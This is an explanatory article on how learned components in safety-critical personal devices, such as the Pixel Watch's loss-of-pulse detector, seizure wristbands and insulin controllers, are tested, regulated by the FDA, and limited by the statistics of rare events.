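# Verifying learned components in safety-critical personal devices

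## Safety devices that contain a learned component

Some safety devices that people wear or carry contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it as rules. This component may determine whether a watch calls an ambulance, whether an airbag inflates around a cyclist's neck, or how much insulin a pump delivers in the next few minutes. Makers, regulators and users need to know how far they can rely on it, but the usual ways of checking software only partly establish this.

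Google's Pixel Watch has a feature that detects a stopped pulse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in February 2025 (Shi, *Loss of Pulse Detection has received U.S. FDA clearance*, 2025). An optical sensor shines light into the wrist and measures how much comes back, which varies with each heartbeat, and an accelerometer measures movement. According to Google's manual, *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), a convolutional neural network (a model that slides small learned filters along a signal) analyses both. When the watch finds no pulse, it vibrates and shows a check-in screen for 15 seconds. It then plays a loud sound during a 20-second countdown, after which it tries to place an emergency call with an automated message and the wearer's location.

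If the network fails to recognise a real cardiac arrest, the watch does nothing, and a wearer who is alone gets no help. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) reports that in Seattle and the surrounding county, 20% of people survive when somebody witnesses the arrest and 4% survive when nobody does. A watch could close at most part of that gap, because it cannot start chest compressions as a bystander can, and it closes none of the gap when it misses the arrest.

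The opposite error is calling emergency services for a healthy person. Google's manual lists falling asleep on a compressed arm as one cause of false alerts, and a heavy sleeper might not wake before the countdown ends. Jake Sunshine, one of the developers, said in an interview for UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026) that needless calls can overload emergency services, which are a public resource. The feature can also miss events. It works only while the wearer is still, and the manual states that the absence of an alert does not mean that nothing has happened.

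### Alarms, airbags and insulin

The pulse feature is a detector, a component that determines from sensor signals whether a dangerous event is happening, and its output is an alarm. *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* notes that several smartwatches on the market detect falls and alert emergency services. Wristbands and watch apps detect convulsive epileptic seizures and alert a relative or other caregiver. In August 2026 Google announced a detector for breathing emergencies, which is available in several European countries and has not been evaluated by the FDA. *How your Pixel Watch steps in if you stop breathing* (Rudrapatna and Gadh, 2026) describes an algorithm that analyses heart-rate, motion and altitude signals and triggers a 30-second countdown and a call if the wearer does not respond. All these alarms leave time for a person to intervene. The wearer can cancel, the caregiver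 can ring back, and the dispatcher can ask questions.

An airbag vest or collar has to inflate before the rider hits the ground. Older riding vests have a cord attached to the saddle that opens a gas canister when it pulls tight. Newer motorcycle vests have an on-board computer that detects the start of a crash using accelerometers, gyroscopes and satellite positioning. The Hövding, a Swedish collar for cyclists, also relied on sensors. The European standard for motorcyclists' airbags, EN 1621-4, was based on mechanically triggered vests. It sets requirements for how fast the bag inflates, how long it stays inflated and how much force it absorbs, but not for which crashes the algorithm must recognise, so certification under the standard does not cover the decision to inflate.

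Insulin dosing differs from the earlier examples because the learned component controls a treatment. A sensor under the skin reports the glucose level every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to cause unconsciousness or death, and too little lets it rise, which is dangerous over a longer time. A dose can't be removed from the body once the pump has delivered it. Counting hits and misses is of limited use in evaluating such a controller, because safety depends on how large its errors are, how long they last and whether one leads to the next.

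### From signal to action

*Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* (Onorati, Regalia and colleagues, 2021) describes how a seizure wristband from the company Empatica turns sensor readings into alarms. An accelerometer takes 32 readings a second, and another sensor measures how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweating, four times a second. Software divides both streams into ten-second windows that overlap by 75%, so a new window is ready every 2.5 seconds. From each window it computes 40 features, which are numbers that summarise properties such as the frequencies in the movement. The team had devised 160 features but kept only 40 because computing power was limited. A model trained beforehand uses the features to estimate the probability that the window contains a convulsive seizure, and a decision rule uses these estimates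 to determine whether to raise an alarm.

The training data included seizures as well as tooth brushing, hand clapping and driving over uneven ground, activities that can produce similar readings on a wrist sensor. The model classifies one window of data every two and a half seconds, or 34,560 windows a day. If every misclassified window set off an alarm, an error rate of one in 35,000 would still cause about one false alarm a day.

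Darvishi (2026), in *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices*, warns that a typical classifier's scores are "not calibrated facts", though they may look like probabilities. A score of 0.9 is calibrated if nine in ten of the windows that receive it contain the event, and training alone does not ensure this. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score at which the device acts, and Darvishi advises testing it against the consequences of false alarms and missed events in the field.

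The action that follows when the threshold is crossed can also fail. In EpiMonitor, a later Empatica product, the wristband sends a Bluetooth message to a phone app, the app contacts the company's servers, and an outside provider then calls and texts the caregiver, according to the clearance summary from the FDA (2024). If the phone's battery is flat, the caregiver gets no alert, even if the detector worked perfectly.

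Google's watch runs more conventional checks before and after its network. According to Shah and Sunshine, the network runs only after a sudden large drop in the pulse signal while the wearer is still. If the network then estimates that a loss of pulse is likely, the watch switches on more lights and light sensors to look for a weak pulse that the first reading missed. Requiring a positive result at every stage reduces false alarms, but it also adds chances to miss a real arrest. If each of three stages detected 95% of real arrests, independently of the others, only 86% would pass all three.

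### What moving the threshold does

The scores for real events overlap with those for ordinary activities. Vigorous tooth brushing may score higher than a weak convulsion, in which case no threshold classifies both correctly. Lowering the threshold catches more events but also causes more false alarms.

The table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off between two thresholds for the same model. Suppose 1,000 people each wear a watch for a year, which gives 365,000 days of wear, and 20 of those days contain an emergency. Each watch raises at most one alarm a day.

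| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies caught | 18 | 14 |
| Emergencies missed | 2 | 6 |
| Days with a false alarm | 400 | 40 |
| Days with no emergency and no alarm | 364,580 | 364,940 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 99.89% | 99.99% |
| False alarms per user-year | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Positive predictive value | 4% | 26% |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the detector catches, here 18 of 20 at the lower threshold. Specificity is the share of event-free periods in which it raises no alarm, here 364,580 of 364,980 days. The false-alarm rate is the number of alarms without an event per unit of wearing time, usually per user-year, and here it is 400 alarms over 1,000 user-years. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that correspond to a real event, here 18 of 418.

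When the event is rare, some of these measures are more informative than others. Between the two columns, false alarms fall tenfold, but specificity changes by only a tenth of a percentage point and looks excellent in both. Accuracy, the share of all days that the detector gets right, is even less informative. A watch that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.995% of days, a higher accuracy than the detector achieves in either column. Darvishi gives the same warning about classifiers that always predict the majority class.

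Positive predictive value depends on who wears the device as well as on the device. If the invented watch, with the same model and its higher threshold, were worn by people who have ten times as many emergencies, it would catch 140 of 200 with about the same 40 false alarms, so 78% of its alarms would be real.

Real products face the same trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. When Onorati and colleagues reran their recordings with a less sensitive setting of the same algorithm, false alarms fell by 68% and sensitivity fell to 0.95. EpiMonitor lets users choose between a "high" sensitivity mode for rest and sleep and a "low" one for light activity. In home recordings made outside periods of rest, the FDA summary reports that the low mode detected 87% of seizures in wearers aged 6 to 21 and 80% in older ones, with 0.34 and 0.25 false alarms a day, or about one every three or four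 days. The younger group had 1,011 detected seizures and 12,808 false alarms, and the older group had 2,896 and 14,308, so only about 7% and 17% of the alarms were real.

EpiWatch, a seizure-detection app for watches, did much better on this measure in hospital monitoring units, but more than half of its alarms were still false. According to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics (2025), the app detected 46 of 47 seizures and raised 0.083 false alarms a day. Over the 16,189 hours of recording, that rate amounts to about 56 false alarms, compared with 46 true ones, which gives a positive predictive value of 45.1%.

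Designers can make the same trade without changing a threshold. Google's breathing detector does not respond once the wearer has been asleep for 30 minutes, to avoid false alarms from sleep apnoea, in which breathing stops and restarts through the night. Rudrapatna and Gadh note in a footnote that the watch will not detect an emergency after that point. Detecting more events while raising fewer false alarms requires better sensors, more representative data or a better model.

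### Why ordinary software checks do not carry over

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a component meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that the device meets its users' needs in practice. A seizure wristband could pass verification by reaching its required sensitivity, but fail validation because users leave it in a drawer after a week of false alarms. FDA rules for seizure monitors call for both, along with written software requirements, clinical testing that reports sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and instructions to clinicians on how to set the threshold, according to the text in Innolitics.

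*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, describes the conventional process, called the V-model. It runs from written requirements through specification and design to testing and maintenance. This works well for the countdown on the Pixel Watch because "Call 20 seconds after the countdown starts unless the wearer has cancelled" is a complete rule. A programmer can implement it, a reviewer can check the code against it, and a tester can cancel at 19 seconds and confirm that the watch doesn't call.

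The requirement to recognise a cardiac arrest is hard to write as a rule. "No pulse at the wrist" is not enough, because a compressed arm can produce the same signal, as can a watch lying on a table that wrongly registers as worn. Every exception an engineer adds needs further exceptions, so the network is trained on examples instead. Google used over 100,000 hours of everyday wear from people whose pulse never stopped, plus recordings from 99 people whose arm arteries the researchers blocked to imitate a loss of pulse. These blockages are staged events, meaning emergencies that researchers imitate or induce under supervision. In *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026) observe that developers have built arrest-detection algorithms largely on simulated or induced arrests. The examples define the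 correct output only for the situations they cover, and nobody has a complete list of the situations they leave out.

Reading the code doesn't help much either. The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and much the same program could be used for an unrelated task, such as recognising birdsong. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers fitted during training. According to the National Academies report, it is impossible in large networks to inspect these numbers for errors or for gaps in what the training data covered. Software testers often measure how many lines of code their tests have run, but a single input to a network runs nearly all of them and reveals almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input. Even a network that makes no errors on its training data is not guaranteed to be correct on new data.

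The report compares a 5% error rate, which researchers consider excellent on a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that software standards allow for in critical subsystems. The software limit seems too strict for a wristband. Onorati and colleagues report that the FDA required the Empatica device to have a sensitivity whose 95% confidence interval stayed above 0.7 and fewer than two false alarms a day. A manufacturer can verify a device against figures like these by measuring how often it errs in a particular group of people over a particular period. That measurement has to take the place of a written rule, because nobody could write one.

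People who work on these devices disagree about what else, if anything, a user should be able to demand. Some would judge the finished device by trials on people, as doctors judge a diagnostic test, regardless of how it works inside. Others ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by many kinds of evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Researchers in formal methods want to prove that the network satisfies safety properties, which are precise statements of what it must never do. Some engineers prefer runtime limits, which are simple, separately checked rules that override or bound the learned component's output while the device is working. The insulin-dosing system GlucOS uses such limits.

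## The case for judging the device by trials on people

Manufacturers and regulators care mostly about whether a device performs well enough when its intended users wear it, and much less about what goes on inside its learned component. When Google's subsidiary Fitbit applied to sell the pulse feature in the United States, it compared the feature with an older Fitbit product that looks for irregular heart rhythms. The clearance summary published by the FDA (2025) attributes the technological differences to "the very specific formulation of the respective algorithms" and concludes that they raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. Fitbit supported this conclusion with measurements on people, and the FDA accepted it.

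The watch reaches an ambulance service only if the sensor sits properly on the skin, the network recognises the lost pulse, the wearer doesn't cancel by accident and the watch finds a connection. A trial of the finished watch can test these steps together, while a study of the network covers only one of them. A trial also doesn't need a written definition of what cardiac arrest looks like at the wrist, which nobody has managed to write. The researchers only need to know, for each test, whether the pulse had stopped. A buyer can compare the resulting number with the number for another device, or with having no device at all.

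Such a trial is harder to design for cardiac arrest, which is too rare to wait for and too dangerous to cause. Google's team had to find a substitute, and much of the value of its results depends on how well the substitute represents a real arrest.

### From a lost pulse to a phone call

The watch makes its decision in three steps, which Shah and Sunshine call gates. The green light that returns from the wrist has a steady part and a smaller part that pulses with each heartbeat. The first gate is an ordinary rule that requires a large, sudden drop in the pulsing part while the accelerometer shows that the wearer is still. The watch already runs the light sensor and accelerometer to measure heart rate and count steps, so this gate uses little extra battery power.

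The second gate is the neural network, the only learned part of the sequence. The third uses extra lights and light sensors to search for a weak pulse. These differ from the first set in colour, brightness and position. The designers meant the whole sequence to detect a lost pulse in less than a minute.

The watch shows the first of its two check-ins only after all three gates have given a positive result. The wearer can cancel it by tapping the screen or deliberately moving an arm, and a returning pulse also cancels it. The second check-in is a countdown with a loud sound. According to Google's manual, moving the wrist no longer cancels it, so the wearer has to tap the screen. The watch tries to place the call after 35 seconds without a response. The designers accepted this delay to avoid needless calls, although it lowers the chance of survival for somebody in cardiac arrest. Shah and Sunshine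 put the loss in survival at 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation.

Since only one gate is learned, a trial of the watch measures the network together with two conventional filters and the wearer's reactions. The clearance summary gives no separate figure for the network. Someone who judges by trials can reply that no separate figure is needed, because the wearer is affected only by whether the call goes out. However, the same network could perform better or worse with a different sensor, and nobody could tell which from the first watch's results.

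Fitbit dealt with this by testing the signal quality of each compatible watch model in the laboratory, including under conditions known to spoil the signal. Google's October 2025 manual reports one set of clinical results for both the Pixel Watch 3 and the Pixel Watch 4. So even here, some of the confidence comes from engineering tests and an argument that the new sensor is similar enough to the old one.

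### A tourniquet in place of a cardiac arrest

Some people lose their pulse under medical supervision when a doctor tests their implanted defibrillator. The doctor sets off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart quivers without pumping blood, and the implant shocks the heart back into a normal rhythm. Google's team asked patients already scheduled for this test to wear a watch during it.

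These recordings show what the sensor picks up when the heart stops pumping, but the procedure is poorly suited to collecting training data in bulk. The team therefore compared them with recordings from people wearing a pneumatic tourniquet, an inflatable cuff that stops blood from reaching the wrist while the heart keeps beating. For each recording, the team split the light signal into its frequencies and took the strongest component in the normal pulse range. Shah and Sunshine report no significant difference between the two groups, so the team built the detector using tourniquet recordings, which are safer and quicker to make.

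The comparison is sensible, and it supports the claim that a pulse stopped by a cuff and a pulse lost to cardiac arrest leave similarly weak signals at the wrist. It doesn't show that the two are fully equivalent, because a test that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that none exists. The test also covered only one property of the light signal. The network uses movement too, and a person in cardiac arrest may gasp or jerk, while a volunteer wearing a cuff is awake and can keep still on request.

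The comparison also covers only one cause of pulse loss. Google's manual lists others, including respiratory failure, overdose and poisoning. If the pulse faded over several minutes in such a case, it might never drop suddenly enough to pass the first gate, and the network would not run. Tourniquets and induced fibrillation both stop the pulse at the wrist quickly, so tests that use them would not reveal this problem.

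The team took more care to avoid another common source of misleading results, testing a network on people it saw in training. Recordings from the same wrist tend to resemble each other, so a network can do well on such a test without doing as well on new people. According to the clearance summary, Fitbit put each participant's development recordings into only one of three sets, for training, tuning or final testing. It fixed the algorithm before running it on the final set. The test therefore fairly measures how the network handles new people under a tourniquet.

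### What the trials measured

Once the algorithm ran on a watch, the team tested it on further groups of people. Two studies measured false calls during everyday wear, and two measured how often the watch detected a lost pulse. In the detection studies, participants acted out situations such as an arrest during sleep or one that begins with a collapse. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that the watch detected 67.23% of the simulated arrests (95% confidence interval 64.32% to 70.05%) and placed one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 user-years.

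The clearance summary and the manual describe the groups in a different way and give slightly different figures.

| Group | Size | Purpose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday wear, no lost pulse | Hundreds of people, over 100,000 hours | Developing the algorithm | |
| Tourniquet recordings | 99 people | Developing the algorithm | |
| First validation study, with and without a pulse | 135 people | Measuring sensitivity and false calls | 69.3% detected (interval 64.3% to 74.1%); one false call in 7.75 user-years, from 131 people |
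| Second validation study, without a pulse | 21 people | Measuring sensitivity further | 64.5% for both studies together, after adjustment for simulated collapses (interval 55.7% to 74.2%) |

Sensitivity is around two thirds in all these figures, so the watch missed about one simulated arrest in three. The lower figure, adjusted for collapses, may be more relevant to someone who is standing or walking when their heart stops, because a fall produces a burst of movement and the watch checks for a lost pulse only when the wearer is still.

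The confidence intervals in the table reflect only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people. Repeating the tourniquet test on thousands more would narrow them, but it would not reduce the doubt about how well a tourniquet simulates a cardiac arrest.

The false-call figures are based on very few events. Shah and Sunshine count one errant call in over 21 person-years of wear, which is also the basis of the rate in *Nature*. The first validation study covered 7.75 user-years, or about three weeks of wear for each of its 131 participants. In one of the studies, the watch showed 16 check-ins, and users cleared 15. A rate calculated from a single call has wide confidence limits, so the difference between one call in 7.75 years and one in 21.67 is weak evidence that the true rates differ.

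Results from ordinary customers are more reassuring on this point. Shi notes that the feature was already available in 14 countries when the FDA cleared it, and Fitbit included data from real use in its application. Users cleared more than 98% of check-ins, and the watch placed one call per 75 person-years, less than a third of the rate in the trials. Jake Sunshine told UniSR in 2026 that false positives after launch had stayed below the level in the earlier research, and that emergency services had not complained of excess calls.

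These accounts contain no similar figure for missed arrests. The watch records each check-in it shows, and the wearer can then report that nothing was wrong, but a missed arrest prompts nobody to send a report. The sensitivity of the Pixel Watch in real use therefore remains an estimate from tests on people with a cuff on their arm.

Google could still argue that catching 67% of cardiac arrests is good enough. A person whose heart stops at home alone has little chance of survival without the watch, so this is a large improvement on catching none. The FDA's statement of intended use follows the same reasoning, describing the feature as opportunistic, meaning that it raises an alert when it happens to have enough data. By that standard, a missed arrest leaves the wearer no worse off than without the watch, unless someone relied on it in place of something better.

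The regulator has asked more of other detectors. For the Empatica seizure wristband, it required the lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 70%. The Pixel Watch would have failed that test, since its estimated sensitivity was only 69.3%. Perhaps the requirements differ because seizure wristbands go to patients with a known illness whose caregivers plan around the alarm, while the watch's detector is an extra feature for people who don't expect an emergency. If so, the required performance depends on what the manufacturer promises as well as on how serious the emergency is.

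### Who counts as an intended user

Trials on people provide evidence about how a device works for the kinds of people who took part. Fitbit recruited a fairly broad group. In the first validation study, 45% of participants were 60 or older and more than half had a body mass index of 30 or above. Skin colour matters for an optical sensor because darker skin absorbs more light. Shah and Sunshine write that they designed the algorithm so that sensitivity would not differ appreciably by skin tone. However, only four of the 135 participants were in the two darkest of the ten grades on the Monk scale, a standard set of skin tones, and the second study had nobody in those grades. Four people are enough to detect only a very large difference in sensitivity.

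The feature is not for anyone under 22, or for people whom a doctor has identified as at high risk of sudden cardiac death, such as those with coronary artery disease. The manual also lists groups on whom the company has not tested it, including pregnant women and people with cognitive impairment, sickle cell disease, nerve conditions or poor blood flow to the wrist. Some of these are also reasons to be careful with a tourniquet, so using one to stage the emergency may have determined who could take part.

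This leaves a gap in the argument from trials. The manufacturer tests the device on its intended users, but it also proposes who those users are, and here it has left out the people most likely to need the alarm. There may be good reasons for that, since people at known high risk should have proper medical monitoring. But customers buy the watch without seeing a doctor, so they have to work out for themselves whether they are excluded. When Fitbit tested the app's instructions on 19 members of the public, three concluded that they were not intended users. Some people do recognise an exclusion, then, but the sample is too small to show how often customers get it wrong.

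### What FDA clearance requires

US law puts every new type of medical device into Class III, the strictest of three classes, until the FDA decides otherwise. A manufacturer can ask for a lower class through a procedure called De Novo. If the FDA agrees that Class II is enough, it writes special controls, which are requirements for that type of device. Later manufacturers can then use a lighter procedure called 510(k), which requires them to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, the predicate. This is the usual route for learned software. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 159 went through 510(k).

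The rule for the Pixel Watch feature began with a different product. In August 2018 Apple asked the FDA to classify its irregular rhythm notification, and the agency put it in Class II a month later. The order, Federal Register's *Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022), covers software that analyses the light signal from a wrist to identify irregular heart rhythms. It sets five special controls:

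- The manufacturer must test the detection algorithm clinically under the conditions in which it expects people to use it.
- It must verify and validate the software, analyse its hazards and document the algorithm's inputs and outputs.
- It must show in non-clinical tests that the device can recognise whether the light signal is good enough.
- It must show that users can operate the device from its labelling alone and understand when to seek medical care.
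- The labelling must summarise the clinical results and describe situations in which the device may perform worse than expected.

The rule requires the manufacturer to measure performance and leaves the FDA to judge whether the result is acceptable. It sets no minimum sensitivity, maximum false-alarm rate or required number of participants. It also does not require a proof about the algorithm or an explanation of individual decisions. The documentation requirement covers the software's inputs and outputs, consistent with the view that its internal workings are the manufacturer's responsibility.

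The pulse feature is meant for use during cardiac arrest, and Fitbit met the clinical requirement by imitating one. It also submitted "basic" software documentation, the lower of two levels in the FDA's 2023 guidance, even though the software can determine whether an ambulance comes. The lower level makes more sense if one accepts that the watch replaces no existing safeguard, so a software failure removes an extra chance of rescue without creating a new danger.

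The choice of predicate is harder to defend. Fitbit's older product checks pulse data for signs of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, and notifies the user, who can see a doctor the following week. The pulse feature acts within a minute and calls an emergency service for someone who may be unconscious. The clearance summary treats the two as similar because both analyse the same kind of signal from the same place on the body and neither gives a diagnosis. But the risks listed in the 2018 classification order are those of a rhythm notification. For false positives, the order mentions unnecessary medical procedures but not needless emergency calls. Fitbit measured such calls anyway, but a less careful manufacturer might have measured only the listed risks.

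In September 2026 the FDA added another kind of heart software to its regulations, listed in FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) as "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". This software uses measurements from routine care to suggest that a patient may have a particular condition and needs further examination. The first product was Viz HCM, which looks for signs of a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Blankenship explains in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (2026) that the order places the software in Class II with special controls and took effect on 11 September, although the classification dates from August 2023.

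The order does not govern the Pixel Watch, because it excludes software that detects irregular heart rhythms. According to the FDA's decision on Viz HCM, the company kept each patient's data within a single part of its development set and tested usability with 16 clinical users. Fitbit took the same precaution against testing on patients whose data had been used in training. However, a clinician reads the Viz result and can order another examination before acting, while the owner of a watch has 35 seconds to respond.

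### Accurate detectors and better outcomes

The main criticism of this system is that it measures whether devices detect things and hardly ever whether patients do better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every device with a machine-learning component that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched the FDA's summaries for clinical trial registration numbers and looked for matching publications. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Of those 34, twelve had posted results, and three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function in daily life.

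In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another substitute for a patient outcome. The Google studies would belong in that group, since sensitivity and false calls are measures of accuracy. Abulibdeh and colleagues partly blame the 510(k) route. If each new device only has to resemble an older one, a lack of evidence about the first can carry over to later devices. They also blame financial incentives, because a company gains a great deal from reaching the market and little from a long trial that might show no benefit.

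The paper's count probably makes the evidence look somewhat thinner than it is, because the method misses studies that nobody registered or that the FDA summary doesn't link to. Fitbit's summary describes two clinical studies but gives no registration number for either, so a search of this kind could easily miss them. In the other direction, the paper describes the 34 trials as prospective, meaning planned before the data were collected, but its breakdown lists four as retrospective. The paper acknowledges that it may have undercounted company studies, and that without a comparison group of devices that contain no AI, it can't show whether the problem is specific to AI.

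Outcome trials would still be rare after a generous correction. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* instead examined the FDA's own documents on 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Of the 368 devices whose documents reported a type of study, six had a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the device.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose studies of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, followed by outcome trials of at least 2,000. That minimum of 2,000 is far too small for a cardiac arrest detector. Shah and Sunshine estimate that capturing hundreds of naturally occurring losses of pulse would take millions of person-years, which is roughly one event per 10,000 person-years. At that rate, the expected number of events among 2,000 people followed for a year is 0.2, so most such trials would record no cardiac arrests.

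A trial of survival would have to be larger still. Suppose 4% of people survive an unwitnessed arrest without the watch. Suppose also, very optimistically, that a call from the watch helps as much as a human witness, raising survival to 20% in the two thirds of arrests that the watch detects. Survival among wearers would then be about 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need around 110 unwitnessed arrests in each of two groups. At one arrest per 10,000 person-years, that would take more than two million person-years of follow-up. If the benefit were smaller, as is more realistic, the trial would need to be even larger.

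So the team's decision to stage the emergency was reasonable, and requiring outcome trials before sale would in practice have kept the watch off the market. The team can offer a chain of inference instead. Shah and Sunshine calculate that turning six unwitnessed arrests into witnessed ones could save one life. This assumes that having a witness explains the whole difference in survival between witnessed and unwitnessed arrests, and a watch can only partly replace a witness. With a sensitivity of two thirds, it would also take about nine arrests among wearers to produce six detections. The benefit could still be substantial, but nobody has measured it.

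The rarity of events is a much weaker reason for not running trials in the rest of the 1,357 devices. More than three quarters are for radiology, where hospitals see large numbers of patients every day, yet Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only three of those 1,059 products. Manufacturers of software that reads common scans can't argue that the events would take millions of years to collect. Trials of some personal devices, such as seizure alarms and insulin controllers, can also record real events in ordinary patients, because people with severe epilepsy may have several convulsions a month and people with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day.

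Detections of natural cardiac arrests have so far been reported one at a time. Van den Beuken and colleagues describe a smartwatch that detected a spontaneous arrest at the end of a patient's life. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* reports one recorded by a wristband, which a data scientist who didn't know about the arrest found by later running the recording through a detector. These cases show that detection can work outside a staged test, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other arrests a detector would have missed. The person-years needed for a proper estimate accumulate once a watch is on sale, at a million a year for every million wearers. To use them, a manufacturer would have to find the wearers whose hearts stopped without the watch raising an alarm, for example by matching its users with ambulance records.

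## The case that trials alone cannot show enough

Trials on people can show that a device usually works, but showing that it almost never fails takes far more data, and for the rarest failures no trial of practical length can supply enough. Engineers worked out this argument when software was taking over critical functions in aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion. Both papers consider black-box testing, which means feeding a program inputs and checking its outputs without looking inside. A trial of a finished watch tests it in the same way, so the argument applies directly.

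### What a trial without failures shows

Suppose a detector misses each real event with probability p, and one miss doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it catches n events in a row is (1 − p)^n. After such a clean run, a tester can ask how large p could be before the result became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the answer is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

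Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after n events without a miss.

To support a claim that a detector misses fewer than 1% of events, a maker therefore needs about 300 real events and no misses. A single miss raises the requirement to about 470 events. Good detectors will often fail this test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half of what the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 events without a miss.

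EpiWatch, the seizure app, caught 46 of 47 seizures in hospital, a measured miss rate of 2%. The same kind of calculation gives an upper bound of nearly 10% for its true miss rate. Even that bound assumes the 47 seizures were independent trials, but several seizures from one patient may resemble each other.

Cardiac arrests are so rare that Google's team had to stage them, and developers cannot observe 300 natural ones before a watch goes on sale.

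### Thirty million hours

An insulin controller works all the time, so failures per hour are a more natural measure than misses per event. The same rule applies, with hours in place of events. To support a dangerous failure rate below one in ten million per hour, testers need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 3,400 years for one pump, or nearly three and a half years for 1,000 patients, if nobody changes the software in the meantime.

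The target is less extreme than it sounds, because a million people wearing such a pump day and night would accumulate 8.8 billion hours a year. At one dangerous failure per ten million hours, nearly 900 of them would suffer one each year. Aircraft makers work with smaller fleets and stricter limits. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at a limit of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure in 30 years.

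Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If it only just met that requirement, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see a single failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which updates an observer's prior belief with the test result. If the observer has no prior opinion and the program has run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer with strong prior beliefs could be more confident, but mostly because of those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester with 1,000 hours available who wants to conclude that the program will probably run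 for a million must believe this almost completely before the test begins.

Simulation can partly solve this problem for insulin dosing, because a controller makes few decisions. A controller that calculates a dose every five minutes makes 360 million decisions in 30 million hours. A computer that simulated each decision in a tenth of a second would finish in about 14 months, and ten computers would need six weeks. Butler and Finelli accept that their argument may not apply to slow systems that can be tested quickly, though they think such systems are rare among the real-time controllers they considered.

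Faster computers have made this kind of testing more practical since 1993. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and to whatever judges whether each output was right. For an insulin controller, the doubt moves to the simulated patient. If the simulation never includes a fever, even a billion decisions will not show how the controller doses someone who has one.

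### The uncertainty around one false call

Shah and colleagues report that the Pixel Watch made one false call per 21.67 user-years, a rate based on a single false call. If false calls occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 3.9 user-years to one per 856 user-years.

If the true rate were at the high end of that range, a study of this length would have only a 2.5% chance of recording one call or fewer, and if it were at the low end, only a 2.5% chance of recording any. For a million wearers, the interval runs from about 1,200 false calls a year, which an ambulance service could ignore, to about 257,000, which it could not. The later figure from customers, one call per 75 person-years, lies well inside the interval, so it is consistent with the trial. But the trial was too small to predict where in the interval the rate would fall.

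### Why fixes and backups don't remove the problem

Engineers usually repair a program when a test exposes a fault, so its reliability should improve as testing goes on. Reliability growth models try to estimate this improvement from the record of failures. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total test time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less.

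A repair can also make a program worse, and only another long run without failures can rule that out. This is a bigger problem for learned components. A programmer may be able to correct one line and show that the rest of the program doesn't depend on it. Retraining a network can change thousands of numbers, so an attempt to detect more falls from bed might change how well the network detects falls on the stairs. The hours of testing on the old network then provide only indirect evidence about the new one.

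Another idea is to build several versions of a program and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours. Without the assumption of independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

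Nobody can establish independence at this level without testing for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a less reliable program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would, because some inputs are difficult for every programmer to handle. Three networks trained on the same tourniquet recordings would probably share even more weaknesses, because none of them would have been trained on the cases the recordings leave out.

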